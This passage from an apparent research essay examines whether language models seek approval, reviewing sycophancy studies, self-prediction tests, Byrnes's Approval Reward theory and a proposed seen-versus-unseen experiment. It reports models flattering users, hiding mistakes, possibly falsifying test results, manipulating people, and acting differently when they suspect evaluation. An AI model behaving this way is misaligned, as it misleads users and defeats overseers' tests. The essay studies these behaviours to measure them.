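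These correlations compare different settings of the same model. A model that gave in to users equally often under every setting would also produce a correlation near zero. So the result shows only that the models' self-descriptions did not track how their sycophancy varied between settings, and the models may still have a stable level of sycophancy.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-knowledge more broadly, with nine evaluations of models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They asked each model to predict how often it would behave a certain way in different situations. For each exam subject, for example, a model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer after a user objected. One Llama model predicted 0% for every subject.

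Across all the evaluations, the models' predictions correlated only .04 with their behavior. The correlation rose to .16 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", and to .22 when a model was asked which of two situations would more often lead it to behave in a certain way. Showing the model the exact test items raised the correlation for its own behavior to .24, but asking about AI agents in general with the same items worked just as well (.28). The predictions seem to reflect general knowledge of how AI systems behave. With the test items in view, a model's answers matched other models' behavior (.25) almost as well as its own (.27).

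The wording of the question did affect the predictions. On six evaluations of harmful behavior, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation. A model with this pattern looks more like Paul than Helen, since its answers are favorable but are a poor guide to what it does. Still, we would also expect a model that wanted approval to describe itself favorably.

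### Why the human interpretation does not carry over

Crowne and Marlowe assumed that high scorers' answers were mostly false. But many of the statements have no true answer for a language model, which has no table manners and no car to check before a long trip.

A model that answers such statements literally may get a high score. Four of the six statements that Anna answered were about playing sick, feeling like smashing things, wanting to tell someone off and feeling unfairly punished. A model with no such experiences could truthfully give the approved answer to all four, which would match Anna's total of four points.

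Some statements do apply to models. For instance, researchers can observe whether a model admits its mistakes. But no one has established how common such behavior is among models, just as no one had for Crowne and Marlowe's students. It is also unclear what to count, because a thousand conversations with one model are not equivalent to a thousand respondents, and a few dozen models, many of them trained on similar text, are a poor substitute for a population.

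The Marlowe-Crowne statements and their scoring key have been in print since 1960, so models have probably also been trained on both, along with articles explaining what high scores are supposed to mean. Salecha and colleagues found similar changes when they paraphrased the Big Five statements, which is evidence against simple recall of the original wording. However, a model that has learned how personality tests work could still recognize a paraphrased statement and choose the answer that sounds better.

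Finally, the answers may reflect a character that developers trained the model to present. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training. Afterward, the models described themselves as more open by about 1.5 standard deviations, more agreeable by about 0.5, and less neurotic by about 1. If developers reward answers that people like, the model will probably describe itself in approved ways. This could happen even if the model has no approval drive, meaning a disposition to pursue others' approval as a goal across situations.

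### What the answers can still show

Comparing a model's answers under different conditions can be informative even when a statement has no true answer. If a model denies gossiping when its answer is public and admits it when the answer is confidential, the audience has affected the answer. Salecha et al. and Malberg et al. both relied on such comparisons. These comparisons show what changes a model's answers, but they do not establish a motive for the change.

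Stable answers also describe the character a model presents to its users. Han and colleagues found that answers to most of their trait scales varied less after post-training. If a new version of a model describes itself as much more agreeable, training has changed its self-presentation, and its developers can check whether its behavior changed too.

Specific questions can also sometimes predict behavior. The correlation of .53 for honesty in separate conversations is higher than most correlations between personality traits and particular actions in people. When the tasks were pooled, two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had correlations of about .65 in separate conversations.

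The evidence is weakest for sycophancy, the behavior in these studies that most resembles seeking approval. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' general predictions of when they would give in to a user correlated only .03 with what they did. The correlation rose to .37 when the models saw the exact questions, but it was .43 when they were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves.

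## How an approval drive in an AI system could be measured

Language models' descriptions of their own sycophancy poorly predict their behavior, so researchers looking for an approval drive have to study the behavior itself. Distinguishing the three things that "approval" can refer to in AI also helps.

Developers can use human approval as a training signal by asking people which of two answers they prefer and then adjusting the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Approval can also produce a habit, such as opening every reply with a compliment. A model with an approval drive would have approval as a goal, so in an unfamiliar situation it would work out what wins approval and then do it.

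Suppose a company trains two writing assistants on ratings from students who prefer feedback that begins with praise, and both learn to praise. An editor then tells them that she thinks little of reviewers who flatter her. One assistant keeps praising her drafts out of habit, while the other becomes blunt. It even invents faults in a sound draft, because the editor seems impressed by reviewers who find faults. An assistant that was only following instructions might also become blunt, but it would have no reason to invent faults. The students could not have told the two assistants apart, just as Paul's and Helen's answer sheets could be identical.

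The training signal does not have to produce either result. If the raters had been strict fact-checkers, the assistants might have learned to give accurate feedback. A model can also learn to flatter from human writing before anyone rates its answers.

### Approval Reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a theory of how the desire for approval arises in people. He describes the brain as a reinforcement learning system, which learns to repeat whatever brings it reward. Some rewards are innate, such as eating when hungry, and he thinks there is another, which he calls "Approval Reward". It makes people feel good when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. Byrnes attributes it to groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem that neuroscientists have not yet identified.

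In Byrnes's theory, imagining another person's reaction also brings a little reward, and this may happen thousands of times a day. Someone whose friends admire honesty can therefore take pride in being honest when nobody is watching. Byrnes uses the theory to explain why people seek credit and status, avoid blame, follow social norms and punish those who break them. He also applies it to long-term plans. A person saving for a car feels proud of the plan right away, which helps them keep saving until they can buy it.

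Byrnes studies how to make a future AI safe if it learns roughly the way a brain does. He expects such a system to pursue its goals ruthlessly unless its programmers build in something to prevent this. He thinks Approval Reward is a large part of why most people are not ruthless. A reward for human happiness alone would not be enough, because the system might decide to keep everyone on drugs. Something like Approval Reward could also make it care about how people want to live.

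Byrnes has strong doubts about the idea. An AI that wanted immediate approval might flatter people, and one that wanted approval in the long run might manipulate them into adoring it. People of similar power can catch and shame one another, but a far more powerful system would have little to fear from being caught. Byrnes thinks pride in being honest might survive such an imbalance. He currently favors trying to build an AI that takes pride in finding and sharing the truth, though he expects even this plan to fail.

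One reader doubted that approval could explain why people began to punish norm-breakers, since punishing someone wins approval only if others already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that punishment may have started for other reasons, such as anger at someone who gets in the way, and later become a sign of good values.

Another reader found the concept too loose, because it can explain even saving for a car, and could not see how to test it against rival theories. This is a serious problem for measurement, because if Approval Reward explains both pleasing observers and behaving well when alone, comparing the two cannot refute it.

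Byrnes thinks current language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learn by imitating people who have it. He takes no position on whether this behavior would last in more capable models, and he does not expect language models to lead to human-level AI. A model that imitates approval-seeking people might copy only their habits, or it might also acquire their goal of winning approval.

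### Where sycophancy comes from

If sycophancy came mainly from training on human approval, it should increase when that training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They used three tests:

- **Facts:** A user disputes the model's correct answer to a math or medical question, with increasing force. The score is how often the model gives up the correct answer.
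- **Opinions:** Users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often it picks the user's side.
- **Advice:** The score is how often the model comforts users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it could have challenged.

The table shows the percentages for one of the models, OLMo 3 7B. In instruction training, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from choices between answers.

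| Test | After learning to predict text | After instruction training | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had acquired most of their sycophancy earlier. OLMo's late jump on opinions came in a final stage meant to reward answers that pass an automatic check. However, developers may have chosen the example answers for instruction training partly because people like such answers, so approval could have influenced the models before preference training.

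In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The episode shows that using approval in training can strengthen a habit such as flattery, but it does not show that GPT-4o had the goal of being liked.

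The effect of an approval signal also depends on who gives it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human preferences between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. For mistaken moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points among users of a public website that compares models, but annotators recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

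Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. This improves on counting all agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right.

Developers now test for sycophancy themselves. OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the new standard model a score of 0.052, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. OpenAI had also used such scores as a reward in training. This training can reduce the behavior the scoring detects, but a model with an approval drive could find less obvious ways to please.

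Agreement is also only one way to please someone. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that a model can praise a user's work without adopting the user's position, or adopt the position without praising the work. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a scale for rating answers to questions that have no objectively correct answer. Ratings of excitement on this scale were associated with positive impressions of the AI, but ratings of obsequiousness were not. So a high sycophancy score doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at winning approval.

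### Changing who sees the answer

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether models agree in order to please. The researchers gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. In some versions, the user endorsed a wrong option. The researchers told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it.

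The user's false belief moved answers toward the wrong option by about the same amount in both conditions. The researchers also checked that the models had understood who would see what. In one check, a model could choose either a message that earned points only if it reached the user or a smaller number of points that did not depend on this.

The result suggests that these models gave too much weight to the user's statement as evidence. Other results fit this explanation, since the same false claim moved the models more when it came from a professor or textbook than when it came from the user. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct, so in resisting users, Opus 5 also rejected good corrections.

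Models may be sycophantic for reasons beyond treating the user's claim as evidence. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. It also found that a user's stated expertise had a negligible effect on sycophancy, although a model weighing evidence should trust experts more.

The test also gave the models little opportunity to seek approval. In both conditions, the researchers told them that only factual correctness would affect their score and limited each answer to one letter. A model might behave differently when it can choose its words and the user has something personal at stake.

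Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, used 200 Reddit posts in which people described their part in a conflict. Seven models first commented on each post as a story about an unnamed narrator, then received the same text as a message from the user. When the models had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld that judgment from the user in 27.7% of cases, GPT-5 in 40.6%, and a Llama model in 46.3%, the highest rate of the seven. The reverse change was rare for GPT-5, which criticized only 3.5% of the users whose behavior it had accepted in the narrator version.

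These shifts are too one-sided to be random variation. However, the researchers asked for a comment on the narrator's actions only in the first version, so part of the difference may come from whether the model treated the prompt as a request for judgment. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where conversational feedback produced more sycophancy than the same kind of exchange presented as an evaluation task.

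When Li and colleagues added that the user had been feeling lonely or distressed, most models became even less critical. An approval drive might explain this, but so might a habit of being gentle with unhappy people.

Personal information has a similar effect on agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A conversation with a different invented person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Perhaps personal conversation makes models more agreeable in general, without them inferring what a particular user wants to hear.

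All of these results can be explained without assuming that the system has a goal of winning approval. The audience had almost no effect in the multiple-choice study, and a habit of speaking gently to the person being addressed could explain the results of the Reddit study.

### Signs inside the models

Researchers can also look for an approval drive in a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They average these numbers separately for answers that show a behavior and answers that do not. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and adding or subtracting it while the model runs can make the behavior more or less frequent.

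*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal directions for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the two kinds of agreement scored about .99 in the early stages of the model's processing but only .07 in the middle stages. Praise stayed below .2 throughout. Changing one behavior had little effect on the others.

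The researchers added the praise to their example answers independently of agreement, which may have made praise and agreement look more separate than they are in ordinary conversation. The steering results are stronger evidence because they are based on what the model wrote when steered.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained a simple classifier to recognize when a model was giving in to users about facts, then tested it on opinions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.91 in a Gemma model and from 0.91 to 0.61 in a Llama model. In some models, then, a detector built for one kind of sycophancy could miss much of another.

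Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of a model's billions of weights to zero, choosing the ones that contributed most to sycophancy about facts. The model then gave in to users less often, but it also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The change had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on validation of users' personal judgments.

These studies are evidence against a single mechanism for all sycophancy, but they do not rule out an approval drive. Helen uses different skills to agree with her professor and to compliment a friend, yet she may want approval in both cases. The equivalent in a model would be a single internal estimate of whether the listener will approve, which influences agreement, praise and the admission of mistakes. To look for one, researchers could train a classifier to predict the listener's approval and then alter the model's estimate. A stronger approval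 drive should make the model disagree more with a listener who enjoys being contradicted.

### A test with four conditions

The experiments on people suggest a behavioral test. People who conform for approval must first know what others think, and they should conform mainly when those others will know how they responded. Researchers can vary both conditions when testing a model.

Suppose a model has to judge a set of false claims for a user named Maria. In half of the cases, she says she believes the claim, and in the other half she gives no opinion. Separately, the model is told either that Maria will read its answer or that the answer will go to a file she cannot open. The table shows how often the model agrees with the false claim.

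| | Maria will see the answer | Maria will not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Her view is known | 60% | 35% |
| Her view is unknown | 20% | 20% |

The model accepts 20% of the claims without knowing Maria's view, presumably through ignorance. Knowing her view adds 15 points when she will not see the answer, perhaps because the model treats her belief as evidence or has a habit of agreeing with users. Acceptance rises another 25 points when she will see the answer.

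The bottom row is needed because being seen might have made the model more agreeable in general. Being seen made no difference when Maria's view was unknown, so the effect is (60 − 35) − (20 − 20) = 25 points. With 400 different claims in each condition, the 95% confidence interval would be about 16 to 34 points. With 100 per condition, it would be about 8 to 42.

Even a reliable effect of 25 points would not prove that the model has a goal. It might have learned a rule to agree with whoever will read its answer, and agreeing usually pleases people. Researchers therefore need situations in which a habit of agreeing, a tendency to give weight to claims, and an approval drive lead to different behavior.

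| Change to the test | Habit of agreeing with the reader | Giving weight to claims | Approval drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria admires people who correct her | Agrees more if she will see | Is unaffected by who will see | Disagrees more if she will see |
| Only her editor, who holds the opposite view, will see | Sides with the editor | Weighs both views, whoever will see | Sides with the editor |
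| The model has made a mistake that Maria would dislike | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Hides it more if she will see |

The first change is the most useful because it separates pleasing Maria from agreeing with her. A model might interpret her admiration for critics as an instruction to be critical, but if so, it should be critical whether or not she will see the answer. The third change tests whether the behavior extends beyond agreement. Researchers could also penalize approval-seeking, for example by taking points away for each false claim the model accepts.

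Researchers could measure the drive by averaging the effect of being seen across many such tasks, counting disagreement as approval-seeking when the reader likes disagreement. They should also report how much the effect varies between tasks. A model with a 25-point effect in one task and none in nine others averages 2.5 points, but it probably has a narrow habit rather than a general drive.

This number would measure only approval that the model can expect to receive. If Byrnes is right, people can also behave well when alone because they imagine a friend's approval. If a model does the same, some of the 15 points that remain when Maria cannot see the answer might come from imagined approval, and the test would not distinguish them from points that come from habit.

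### Seeking approval or avoiding disapproval

A model might change its answers for Maria to get praise or to avoid criticism, the two motives Helen and Nora showed when they chose between leading a seminar and taking notes. To test which, researchers could tell the model that Maria responds only to answers she likes, only to answers she dislikes, or to none at all.

Suppose the model agrees with a user's false claims 35% of the time when she never responds, 40% when she can only praise, and 55% when she can only criticize. The possibility of praise adds 5 percentage points and the possibility of criticism adds 20, so the model is mainly avoiding disapproval. If the user usually praises the model, it might interpret her silence as disapproval, so the instructions would have to make clear that she will not know about answers she does not respond to.

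Researchers could also give the model a choice like Helen and Nora's, between a routine summary, which Maria will not comment on, and a bold proposal, which she is equally likely to praise or criticize.

Researchers could also separate the motives by studying cheating, as in the experiments on people. They could check whether a model falsifies its results on a programming task only after failing most of the tests, which would fit avoidance, or also after passing most of them.

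Li and colleagues found some behavior that resembles avoidance. When users described their feelings, models often stopped evaluating the users' statements instead of openly agreeing with them. A noncommittal reply protects a model from criticism but is unlikely to win much admiration. It may also just be tactful.

### Models that suspect a test

All the comparisons between seen and unseen answers depend on the model believing what it is told about its audience. But models sometimes write during safety evaluations that the situation looks like a test. A model that suspects a test may assume that researchers will read the "unseen" answers too. It could then behave the same way in both conditions, and the comparison would show no difference even if the model had an approval drive.

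A test could also appear to find an approval drive where none exists. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models' wording changes depending on whether the instructions describe them as monitored. This change could come from the associations of words like "monitored" rather than from a wish for approval. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing each audience in several ways and by including readers whose opinion of the model does not depend on its answer.
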